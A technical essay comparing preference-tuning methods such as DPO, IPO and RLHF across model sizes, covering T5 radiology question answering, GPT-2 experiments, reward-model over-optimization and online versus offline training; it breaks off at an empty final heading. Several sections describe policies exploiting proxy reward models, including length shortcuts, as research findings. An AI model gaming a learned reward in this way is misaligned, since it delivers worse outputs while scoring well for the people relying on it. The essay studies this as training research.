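In *Clinical Reading Comprehension with Encoder-Decoder Models Enhanced by Direct Preference Optimization*, Al Nahian and Kavuluru (2024) trained T5 models to answer questions about radiology reports. They used RadQA, a dataset of about 6,000 questions on the reports of 100 patients. The model has to copy the passage that answers the question, or write "no answer" if the report doesn't contain one.

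Al Nahian and Kavuluru built the preference pairs without human comparisons. The preferred output was always the answer marked in the dataset, and the rejected outputs came from two automatic methods. For the model-based method, they trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 on half of the training questions, had it answer all of them and kept its wrong answers, then repeated this with the other half. For the rule-based method, a program produced wrong answers by shortening or extending the marked answer, or by taking a passage from elsewhere in the report. For a question about kidney stones, the marked answer was "without evidence of hydronephrosis or renal calculi", and the rejected answers included the fragment "evidence of hydronephrosis" and the answer to another question, "kidneys are normal in appearance".

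The main measure was F1, which scores word overlap with the marked answer. The fragment "evidence of hydronephrosis" has three of the answer's seven words and no others, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 3/7. Its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.6. Al Nahian and Kavuluru kept only wrong answers with an F1 below 0.9, which left 3,280 model-based and 3,716 rule-based pairs. They made another 3,089 model-based pairs from the mistakes of Flan-T5-3B, a version of T5 further trained on instructions for many tasks. The table shows F1 on the test set.

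| Model | SFT | DPO, model-based pairs | DPO, rule-based pairs | DPO, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large (770M) | 71.10 | 71.62 | 71.36 | 71.20 |
| T5-3B | 72.29 | 74.29 | 74.03 | 75.18 |
| Flan-T5-3B | 76.38 | 77.48 | 77.40 | 77.41 |

DPO added 0.1 to 0.5 points for T5-Large, 1.7 to 2.9 for T5-3B and 1.0 to 1.1 for Flan-T5-3B. Al Nahian and Kavuluru conclude that a smaller model is less likely to benefit. But T5-Large gained the most in exact match, the share of answers identical to the marked one. Its best DPO run gained 1.45 points, compared with 0.89 for T5-3B and 0.22 for Flan-T5-3B. These gains amount to about 13, 8 and 2 more correct answers out of 894.

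### How much could be chance?

F1 for a single question lies between 0 and 1. Half of T5-Large's answers matched exactly and the rest averaged about 0.42, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.36 across questions. With 894 questions, the standard error of one model's average F1 is $0.36/\sqrt{894}$, or about 1.2 points.

Comparing each model before and after DPO is more precise, because both versions answer the same questions. If DPO changed F1 by 0.5, up or down, on a fifth of the questions, the standard error of the gain would be $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.5^2}/\sqrt{894}$, or about 0.75 points. A gain would then have to exceed about 1.5 points to be significant at the 5% level. On that assumption, T5-3B is the only one of the three models with significant gains.

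Showing that T5-3B gained more than T5-Large is harder because both gains are uncertain. The standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points, so a difference must exceed about 2.1 points to be significant. T5-3B's gain was larger by 1.5 points with model-based pairs, 1.5 with rule-based pairs and 2.8 with both, so only the last difference is significant. Even this calculation understates the uncertainty, because the test questions concern only about ten patients and so aren't independent, and the table appears to rest on one training run per setting. T5-3B also gained 1.3 to 1.8 points more on the development set, but Al Nahian and Kavuluru used that set to decide when to stop training. A larger F1 gain for the larger model is plausible but not established.

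### The choice of loss

Al Nahian and Kavuluru also tried three alternatives to DPO on the 3-billion-parameter models: IPO, which uses a squared loss; KTO, which learns from outputs labeled individually as good or bad instead of from pairs; and RSO, which Liu and colleagues introduced as a way of choosing pairs but which here serves as a loss. On T5-3B, test F1 was 74.31 for RSO, 74.29 for DPO, 74.24 for KTO and 73.41 for IPO. On Flan-T5-3B, it was 77.48 for DPO, 77.24 for RSO, 77.20 for KTO and 76.79 for IPO. Al Nahian and Kavuluru conclude that DPO outperforms the others, but all of these gaps are within sampling error.

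A larger comparison on a decoder-only model also found little difference between losses. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 with DPO and 19 variants of it, five times each, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Li found no variant significantly better than DPO. Only SimPO, which drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens, was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. At 7 billion parameters, however, SimPO did best of the five methods Li tested, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. A developer who chooses a loss by testing on a small model may therefore choose the wrong one for a larger model.

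### Models below 1 billion parameters

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, tested DPO on GPT-2, a decoder-only model with 124 million parameters. In their first task, the model had to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. They had 283,000 training examples and treated the correct label as the preferred output and the wrong label as the rejected output. Accuracy rose from 89.87% after SFT to 90.05% after DPO, which is about 73 more correct answers out of 40,430 question pairs. They ran each setting once and used the same question pairs to choose the best checkpoint and to measure its accuracy.

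One would expect a small gain here at any size, because with only two labels DPO is nearly the same training as SFT. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct label and $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds. The DPO loss that Feng and Yang give has no reference model, so the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\log \sigma(z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta z)$$

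with $\beta = 0.2$. Both fall as the odds of the correct label rise. They differ in how they weight the examples: DPO puts relatively more weight on those the model already gets right. When Feng and Yang skipped SFT and ran only DPO, accuracy still reached 89.46%.

Their second task was to continue a Shakespeare sonnet from its first three lines. The preferred output was Shakespeare's continuation and the rejected one was GPT-2's. DPO raised chrF, which measures overlap in short character strings, by 0.28 points with 65 pairs and by 0.19 with 97, but added nothing with 325. A single SFT model's score varied about as much between random seeds (standard deviation 0.28), and the evaluation used only 12 poems. These results are too noisy to show whether DPO helped.

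Preference tuning can work on small chat models. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) introduced a method called MMPO and tested it on models with 135 million, 360 million and about 1 billion parameters. The paper reports that MMPO gave consistently higher win rates with little loss of general ability. The win rates compare each model with its own SFT version, and the paper cautions against comparing them across sizes.

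*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) compares Pythia models, an open decoder-only family, with 125 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. Win rates after SFT and after DPO both rose with model size, and DPO's advantage over SFT stayed roughly constant. PPO's win rate rose faster than either between 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Whether small models gain less may therefore depend on the tuning method.

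### Small models can please people and still lose ability

The best-known evidence on size comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Researchers at Anthropic applied RLHF to seven decoder-only models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. An earlier Anthropic study, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), found that the benefits of modest interventions grow with model size.

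Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks of knowledge, commonsense reasoning and text completion. When the prompt contained no worked examples, RLHF lowered the average for small models and raised it for those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Models with extra training on Python code showed the same pattern on programming problems. Bai and colleagues called the losses an "alignment tax" and warned that anyone who studied only small models could draw the wrong conclusion about large ones.

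In human preference comparisons, however, RLHF helped small models about as much as large ones. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with pairs of models and choose the better answer at each turn, then converted the choices into Elo scores. These are rescaled Bradley-Terry scores, so equal gains in Elo are equal gains in the log-odds of winning. The scores with and without RLHF formed roughly parallel lines when plotted against model size, and even models less than a fiftieth the size of the largest one improved.

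The rewards during training are consistent with this. When all the policies trained against the same reward model, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The slopes were similar across sizes, so small and large policies gained about as much reward for the same amount of change. This held only while training was stable, and the smaller models were generally harder to keep stable.

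So the small models got better at what RLHF trained them for and worse at other things. Bai and colleagues suggest this happened because smaller models are much more prone than larger ones to forget old abilities when they learn new ones. Their setup may have made the forgetting worse. They used a KL coefficient of 0.001, so small that they thought the penalty might be unnecessary, while Huang and colleagues used 0.05 in their summarization experiments. The 52-billion-parameter models had also written almost all of the answers in the comparisons, which Bai and colleagues say may have favored large policies.

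The encoder-decoder Gemma models fit this pattern loosely. Only the smallest one's benchmark average fell after RLHF, and the changes were small enough to be noise. In SLiC-HF, however, crowd workers judged T5-Large's summaries slightly more factual after tuning. Worse performance on trivia questions may not matter to a developer who needs only a summarizer.

### When larger models gain less

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found the opposite trend on mathematics, coding and science questions. They trained decoder-only GLM policies with 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain from RLHF fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest.

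One possible reason is that the reward model was too small for the largest policy. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) suggests that a policy benefits less from a reward model much smaller than itself. But the gains in Hou and colleagues' experiment still shrank with policy size when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, so the reward model's size can't be the whole explanation. A large policy also gets more questions right before RLHF, which leaves it less room to improve.

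Hou and colleagues tested no models below 9 billion parameters, so extending their trend to a 770-million-parameter T5 would be a guess. Li's experiments on Qwen 2.5 cover smaller models. Li applied SFT and DPO separately to the same instruction-tuned model, rather than one after the other. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

| Size | Before | SFT | DPO | Gain from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
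| 0.5B | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 | +14.4 |
| 1.5B | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 | +17.9 |
| 3B | 10.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 | +3.8 |
| 7B | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 | +8.0 |

DPO helped the 0.5-billion-parameter model more than the 7-billion-parameter one in percentage points, but it removed 33% of the larger model's errors and only 18% of the smaller one's. The comparison also depends on the measure in SLiC-HF, where T5-Large gained more percentage points than the 11-billion-parameter T5 but less in log-odds. No single measure suits every purpose, so anyone who claims that small models gain less needs to say which measure they are using.

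The comparison with SFT is more useful to a developer. Up to 3 billion parameters, SFT on correct solutions did at least as well as DPO, but at 7 billion it did much worse. Some of this comes from formatting. Before tuning, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% when answers in any format counted but only 10.7% when they had to be in the required format, so part of its improvement could come from learning to format answers it could already find. The 7-billion-parameter runs also used LoRA, while the main runs at smaller sizes updated every weight. However, LoRA made little difference when Li tried both methods at 3 billion.

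### What might hold small models back?

Several explanations could account for small gains like those of GPT-2 and T5-Large, and the experiments can separate some of them.

How much a small model gains seems to depend heavily on the task. T5-Large gained at most half a point of F1 on radiology questions, but its win rate nearly doubled when SLiC-HF trained it to summarize. F1 and win rates aren't comparable, but preference tuning can clearly change a 770-million-parameter model a lot. On the radiology questions, SFT had already trained the model on every preferred answer, so the wrong answers were the only new information in the pairs. The pairs in the GPT-2 experiment on Quora questions had even less to add, because the wrong label follows from the right one. Human comparisons of summaries had much more to add.

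A strong starting point also seems to reduce the gain. Flan-T5-3B and T5-3B have the same architecture and size, but Flan-T5-3B started 4 points higher on the radiology questions and gained less from DPO with every set of pairs. Feng and Yang got a similar result with GPT-2. When they trained it with LoRA, it reached only 87.70% after SFT and gained 0.78 points from DPO, compared with 0.18 points when they updated every weight. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the radiology scores are noisy and the GPT-2 results come from single runs. A strong starting point can't explain T5-Large's small gain in F1, though, because T5-Large had the lowest score of the three T5 models before DPO.

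GPT-2 gained 0.18 points on Quora questions with 283,000 pairs, so a shortage of pairs doesn't explain that result. It probably doesn't explain T5-Large's result either, because T5-Large's gain fell from 0.52 points to 0.10 when combining the model-based and rule-based pairs roughly doubled the data. T5-3B, by contrast, gained more with the combined set, and also as the number of pairs rose from 500 to 2,000. A lack of data is still a reasonable explanation for the sonnet results, which used 65 to 325 pairs. The 325 pairs came from only 65 poems, which may be why they helped less than 97 pairs from 97 poems.

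More data doesn't reliably help large-scale RLHF either. In Hou and colleagues' runs, most of the improvement came early, and later training raised the reward but had little effect on benchmark scores. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell when the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, and suggests that good prompts are scarce.

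The radiology experiment tests fairly directly whether T5-Large suffered from pairs written by another model. The model-based pairs contained T5-3B's mistakes rather than T5-Large's, which gave T5-3B an advantage. But neither model wrote the rule-based pairs, and T5-3B gained 1.5 points more than T5-Large with both sets. If the source of the pairs were the main problem for T5-Large, the gap should have been smaller with the rule-based pairs. Bai and colleagues' results don't allow such a test, because policies of every size relied on comparisons of answers from the 52-billion-parameter models.

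In RLHF, developers often pair a small policy with a small reward model, so the effects of a weak reward model can look like a limit of the policy. When Huang and colleagues trained reward models on summary comparisons, accuracy was 62.8% at 1 billion parameters, 66.9% at 2.8 billion and 68.9% at 6.9 billion. The smallest agreed with GPT-3.5 in only about 40% of comparisons, which is worse than chance. A better reward model can help even a 9-billion-parameter policy. When Hou and colleagues replaced a 9-billion-parameter reward model with a 32-billion one, the average score of their 9-billion-parameter policy rose from 52.3 to 53.5, compared with 50.7 before RLHF. On a test of general chat, however, the smaller reward model gave better results. A weak reward model can't explain the radiology results, because the marked answers decided which output was better.

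That leaves the learning rate and the model's capacity as the main candidates for T5-Large, if its smaller gain is real. Al Nahian and Kavuluru tuned their settings on the development set but report a single DPO learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-7}$, for all three models. Smaller models often need higher rates, and *Tulu 3* used a lower rate for its 70-billion-parameter model than for its 8-billion-parameter one. SLiC-HF used a rate twenty times as high for the same T5-Large, though with a different loss. T5-Large may therefore not have moved far enough from its SFT version. This explanation fits GPT-2 less well, because Feng and Yang tried three learning rates and the results barely changed. The lowest rate did best, so an even lower one might have helped a little.

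If a model lacks capacity, no setting of its weights comes close to the best policy $\pi^*$. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) argues that a policy needs enough scale to avoid this, and that online DPO then improves little on ordinary DPO. T5-Large doesn't seem limited in this way in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where better-chosen pairs considerably raised its win rate on dialogue. Feng and Yang conclude from GPT-2 that preference tuning becomes effective only when model capacity and data are sufficiently large, but they didn't train a larger model, so their results can't separate the effect of capacity from that of the task.

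A small experiment would help distinguish a capacity limit from a learning rate that is too low. It would measure how often T5-Large ranks its own training pairs correctly after DPO, then repeat the run at several higher learning rates. If the model still ranks many pairs wrongly, a lack of capacity becomes more likely. If it ranks them correctly but F1 on new questions still doesn't improve, further training on those pairs would probably add little.

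## Do over-optimization and the advantage of fresh samples appear at every size?

Two well-known findings about preference tuning hold for small encoder-decoder models as well as for larger decoder-only ones. The first, over-optimization, is that training too hard against a learned reward eventually makes outputs worse. The second is that training on outputs the model has just written works better than training on a fixed set. One of the main sources for the second finding is a set of experiments on T5, though people usually cite the finding for large chat models. The smallest T5 in those experiments had 770 million parameters, so what happens at 60 or 220 million is still an open question.

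### A reward model in place of human judges

Measuring over-optimization requires comparing the learned reward with true quality at many points during training, and human labels for that many outputs would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a large reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had built for InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the output with the higher score in each pair was always marked as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies. Because the gold model made all the labels, its score counts as true quality in this set-up.

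They optimized with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which changes no weights. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates $n$ outputs and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 outputs. The proxy scored this answer 0.23 and the gold model scored it 0.48. From 100 outputs, the proxy picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. The larger sample included an output that the proxy badly overrated. But from 30,000 outputs, the proxy picked an answer about potholes that the gold model scored even higher than the sponge. Results on single prompts are erratic, and a clear trend appears only in averages over many prompts.

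### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n the KL has an exact value, $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and found that the score then followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

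The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient in DPO. Roughly, $\alpha$ determines how fast quality rises, and $\beta$ determines how strongly over-optimization reduces it.

In a made-up example, best-of-n has $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.15$. The slope of the curve, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, reaches zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, which is a KL of 4 nats, or about 150 samples per prompt. The score there is $\alpha^2/4\beta = 0.6$ standard deviations of the gold score. At $d = 4$ the gain is back to zero.

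For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and its height is $\beta d$. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the score peaks at 1.5, at a KL of about 55 nats. If $\beta$ falls by 10%, to 0.18, the KL at the peak nearly doubles and the peak score rises to 1.9.

This sensitivity matters because $\beta$ depends on the size of the reward model. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted the reinforcement-learning runs for every proxy, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, and $\beta$ again fell. With a larger reward model, the policy can therefore be optimized further before quality drops. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the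 scores up to $n = 60{,}000$.

More data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Training four times over the same 2,000 comparisons left the validation loss at 0.684, close to the 0.693 of guessing, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The BART project of Chen and colleagues, with about 3,000 comparisons, would have been just above this threshold, though the threshold may be lower for a narrow task.

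The size of the policy mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

A KL penalty didn't help either, at least with the settings Gao and colleagues used. Like early stopping, it kept the policy closer to its starting point but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from it.

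### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO can over-optimize even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using the Reddit summarization data and decoder-only Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO, IPO and the SLiC hinge loss at seven KL coefficients each, and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with the reference summaries. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL grew. Runs with a loose KL constraint often peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. IPO was the least prone to this.

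Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula, with win rates in place of gold scores, fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. But a quadratic in $d$, which is their best-of-n formula plus a constant, fitted about as well. The rise and fall in win rate is well supported, but these data are not enough to choose between the two formulas.

Under the same constraints, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further from its starting point than the larger models and began to over-optimize almost immediately. This seems to conflict with the GPT-3 result, in which two policy sizes peaked at the same KL. The two results may be compatible because a DPO policy serves as its own reward model, so shrinking the policy also shrinks the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that small reward models fail sooner. Rafailov and colleagues also found that the smaller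 models' implicit rewards depended more on length, a shortcut that might be expected in a weak reward model.

They attribute over-optimization to the comparisons leaving most of the policy undetermined. Suppose there are three possible summaries, and two annotators disagree about which of the first two is better, while nobody has judged the third. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy gives the first two equal probability. Each could have a probability of one half, or both could have almost none while the third has nearly all of it. Real datasets cover only a minuscule share of the possible outputs, so there are many ways for likelihood displacement to occur.

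*Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern on Anthropic's dialogue data. Offline DPO kept getting better at ranking held-out comparisons even after its win rate started to fall. With GRPO and a learned reward model, reward and win rate rose together over the range tested, though win rate might have peaked in a longer run too.

### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple argument. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different outputs, so at best it can reveal which of those $2M$ is the best. If quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $N$ random draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average. A KL budget of $K$ sets a second limit, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.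 The possible gain $\Delta$ therefore satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The part that depends on $K$ is proportional to $d$, like the early part of the best-of-n curve.

To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the peak gold score over best-of-n runs with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, $\log M$ did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$, so it is unclear which fits better at that size. $\sqrt{M}$ explained much less, at 80.3%.

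Under the favoured formula, going from 3,000 to 30,000 comparisons adds $0.38b$ to the peak, and going from 30,000 to 300,000 adds $0.34b$. A small team therefore gains about as much from a tenfold increase as a large laboratory gains from a far more expensive one. However, these experiments only selected or reweighted outputs from a decoder-only model, and nobody has checked the formula on a policy whose weights change during training.

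### Tang and colleagues' experiments on T5

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is often the source for the claim that online training beats offline training. Every model in the study was a T5, trained with Google's T5X software. The policy had 770 million parameters by default, with versions of 3 billion and 11 billion to test the effect of scale.

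The set-up follows Gao and colleagues. An 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on human comparisons served as the gold judge and relabelled those comparisons. The offline policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, a 770-million-parameter proxy judge was trained on the same pairs. The policy then generated two new outputs for each prompt, the proxy chose between them, and the policy trained on that choice.

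In theory, the online policy has no advantage in information, because the proxy is trained only on pairs labeled by the gold judge, and the offline policy trains on those same pairs directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that acts in its environment gets true rewards that a passive learner lacks. Here, the online policy's extra feedback comes from the proxy, which only approximates the gold judge.

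The four tasks used OpenAI's Reddit summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and side-by-side chatbot comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Both policies used the IPO loss with a target of $\frac{1}{2}$ instead of 1, so each pair contributes $(m - \frac{1}{2})^2$. The lower target only rescales the KL coefficient. With Tang and colleagues' default coefficient of 0.1, the loss reaches its minimum when the preferred output's odds against the rejected one are $e^5$, or about 148, times what they were in the SFT model. Beyond that point IPO lowers the odds, whereas DPO would keep raising them.

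Tang and colleagues plotted each checkpoint's win rate against its KL divergence from the SFT model. The gold judge decided the wins, and the opponent was a strong policy trained online with that same judge. Under both online and offline training, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased on all four tasks, so over-optimization also occurs in a 770-million-parameter encoder-decoder model. At the same KL divergence, the online policy generally won more often, and its peak win rate was higher on every task. The difference was large for summarization and helpfulness and smaller for the other two tasks.

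The comparison partly favored offline training, because the offline results pooled several learning rates, KL coefficients and training lengths, while the online runs used one fixed group of settings. However, earlier work had tuned those fixed settings extensively for summarization. The SFT model had also trained on both outputs of every pair, so the offline pairs were close to what it would write itself. The study measured win rates on training prompts, so it doesn't show how well the online advantage carries over to new ones.

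### Why the online policy won

If the online policy did better because it trained on more varied outputs, an offline policy trained on the same outputs should do equally well. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, in order, with the proxy's preference labels. Offline training on this record in its original order reproduced the online run because the updates were identical. They then shuffled the record and trained on it again.

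| Training pairs for the offline policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Existing comparisons | the offline baseline |
| Pairs from an online run, in order | same as online training |
| The same pairs, shuffled | little better than the baseline, except on Chatbot Arena |
| Two outputs from the finished online policy | barely better than SFT |
| One from the finished policy, one from an early stage of it | no better than the baseline |
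| One from an early stage, one from the SFT model | about level with the baseline |

Shuffling the data removed most of the advantage of fresh samples, even though the outputs and labels stayed the same. The advantage seems to depend on each pair coming from a policy close to the one learning from it. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the two policies don't have to match exactly.

The last three rows of the table are also evidence against the idea that offline training only needs better examples. The finished online policy wrote the best outputs, but the SFT model learned almost nothing from pairs of them. Pairs helped when at least one output resembled the SFT model's own writing. Similarly, Liu and colleagues' T5 policies learned more from pairs of the SFT model's samples than from existing comparisons.

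The usual theoretical explanation, which is based on coverage, doesn't fit this result well. In Raheja and Pochhi's version, offline methods are guaranteed to find the best policy only if the data cover everything that any policy might generate, while online methods need coverage only of what the best policy would generate. Training on the shuffled data gave worse results than the online run, even though the coverage was the same. Coverage may determine which policy training can reach in principle, but it doesn't seem to explain how training progressed here.

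Another possibility was that the proxy ranked pairs more accurately than the offline policy, and it did. Tang and colleagues used the policies to rank pairs by checking which output had gained more log-probability since SFT. The offline policies peaked at around 70% accuracy, while the proxies reached 70% to 90%. But accuracy had little correlation with win rate among the offline runs, and the online policies, which produced the best outputs, ranked the fixed pairs at or below chance. An online policy doesn't have to fit any fixed set of pairs, because new ones replace them as soon as it improves.

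Accuracy on held-out comparisons may therefore be a poor measure for monitoring a DPO run. In the Pythia experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found no relation between ranking accuracy and win rate within any model size.

The loss function explains part of the gap. Tang and colleagues also tried best-of-2, which is plain supervised training on the better output of each pair. Online training still did better than offline training on most tasks, but with this loss the shuffled data worked about as well as the online run. On Chatbot Arena, ordinary offline data did just as well. The order of the data seems to matter mainly for losses that lower the probability of one output relative to another.

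### Does the gap close as the policy grows?

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 3- and 11-billion-parameter policies, keeping the 770-million-parameter proxy. For each size, they took the 90th percentile of win rates across all runs and divided it by the online result for that size. On two of three tasks, increasing the policy size about fourteenfold brought the shuffled-data results much closer to the online ones. The gap between ordinary offline and online training also shrank, but much more slowly, and might eventually stop shrinking. Chatbot Arena showed no clear pattern.

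The proxy stayed small throughout, which probably makes offline training compare too favorably with online training at 11 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues expect a larger proxy to raise the online peak and widen the gap again. The larger policies also trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps, so size was not the only difference.

As with GPT-3, policies of different sizes peaked at similar KL values. The gap closes slowly as model size increases, so fresh samples help a 770-million-parameter summarizer at least as much as they help a larger T5.

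### Decoder-only models show the same gap

Two groups studied related questions on decoder-only models at about the same time. Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO and focused on implementing PPO well. Tajwar and colleagues investigated when fresh samples help. According to Tang and colleagues, both groups also found that sampling from the current policy is important.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how fresh the samples need to be by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on pairs of its own outputs. The offline run used only outputs generated before training began. The other runs updated the model that generated the outputs to match the current policy every 100, 10 or 5 steps, or at every step.

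| Training | Win rate on AlpacaEval (chat) | Accuracy on Math500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| DPO, updated every 100 steps | not reported | 58.9% |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| DPO, updated every 5 steps | 78.7% | not reported |

Fully online DPO scored 83.1% on AlpacaEval and GRPO scored 75.2%. The fully online methods scored about 58% on mathematics. Offline DPO achieved only about half of the available improvement, although its pairs came from the same model and judge as the online runs and differed only in being out of date. Updating every 10 steps worked nearly as well as updating at every step, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling does no harm.

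More recent work supports other parts of the T5 results. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that iterative DPO, which alternates between sampling and training, consistently beats offline DPO. It also reports that separate preference models classify newly generated samples better than a DPO policy does.

Fresh samples don't prevent over-optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used online DPO to train decoder-only Qwen3 models to write stories, and a 32-billion-parameter gold judge rated the results. One 4-billion-parameter policy climbed to 803 Elo points, then fell to 501 by the end of the run. On the usual Elo scale, the final policy would beat the peak one only about 15% of the time. The proxy judge in that run reasoned before answering. It was more accurate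 on fixed pairs than a judge of the same size that answered directly, but the policy trained with the direct judge peaked higher, at 961. Accuracy on a fixed set was a poor guide to which judge would train the better policy, as it was to which T5 policy was best.

### When offline training keeps up

Tajwar and colleagues also found that online training has no clear advantage when the highest-reward outputs already lie within the range of the offline data, because sampling then can't find anything better. Narrow tasks may often meet this condition. In Al Nahian and Kavuluru's radiology experiment, for instance, the preferred output in every pair was the correct answer. Being narrow doesn't guarantee that a task meets the condition, though, since summarization had one of the larger gaps in the T5 experiments.

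Chatbot Arena is the clearest case on T5. Tang and colleagues suggest that supervised training on the better output may be enough for this dataset.

Offline training can also be preferable because it is cheaper. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses offline DPO because training research agents online is so expensive. Its roughly 21,000 pairs come from the SFT model's own attempts, which the T5 results suggest is the right kind of data to use. The saving would matter less for a small summarizer, whose short outputs are cheap to generate.

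### Fresh outputs and fresh judgements

In the T5 experiments, "online" training sampled new outputs from the policy but scored them with a fixed proxy. The proxy was never trained on these outputs, and it became less accurate as the policy moved away from the proxy's training data. Collecting new judgements during training could prevent this.

Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough prediction of the benefit. Suppose the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and gets a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final score is

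$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

With the illustrative values of $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, four stages would raise the score at the old peak from 1.5 to 3.5. Gao and colleagues present this as following from their assumptions and did not test it.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, did test continual judgements, on a decoder-only Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. They simulated human judgements with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their baseline, which they call offline RLHF, gathered all its judgements on the starting model's outputs and then trained the policy on fresh samples, so it corresponds to what Tang and colleagues call online. Their best method updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons and collected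 judgements where the reward model was most uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 judgements, it matched the baseline's result from 200,000. The thousandfold saving they project at a million judgements is an extrapolation.

Keeping a separate reward model was important. When Asghari and colleagues instead updated the policy directly from the judgements, as online DPO does, the policy improved only somewhat on the baseline. Online training was also prone to a sudden collapse in win rate, which they prevented by adding a small positive constant to each training signal. None of this work covers a small encoder-decoder model, where frequent new judgements might be practical but a reward model of the policy's size would be weaker.

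### Which numbers to measure again

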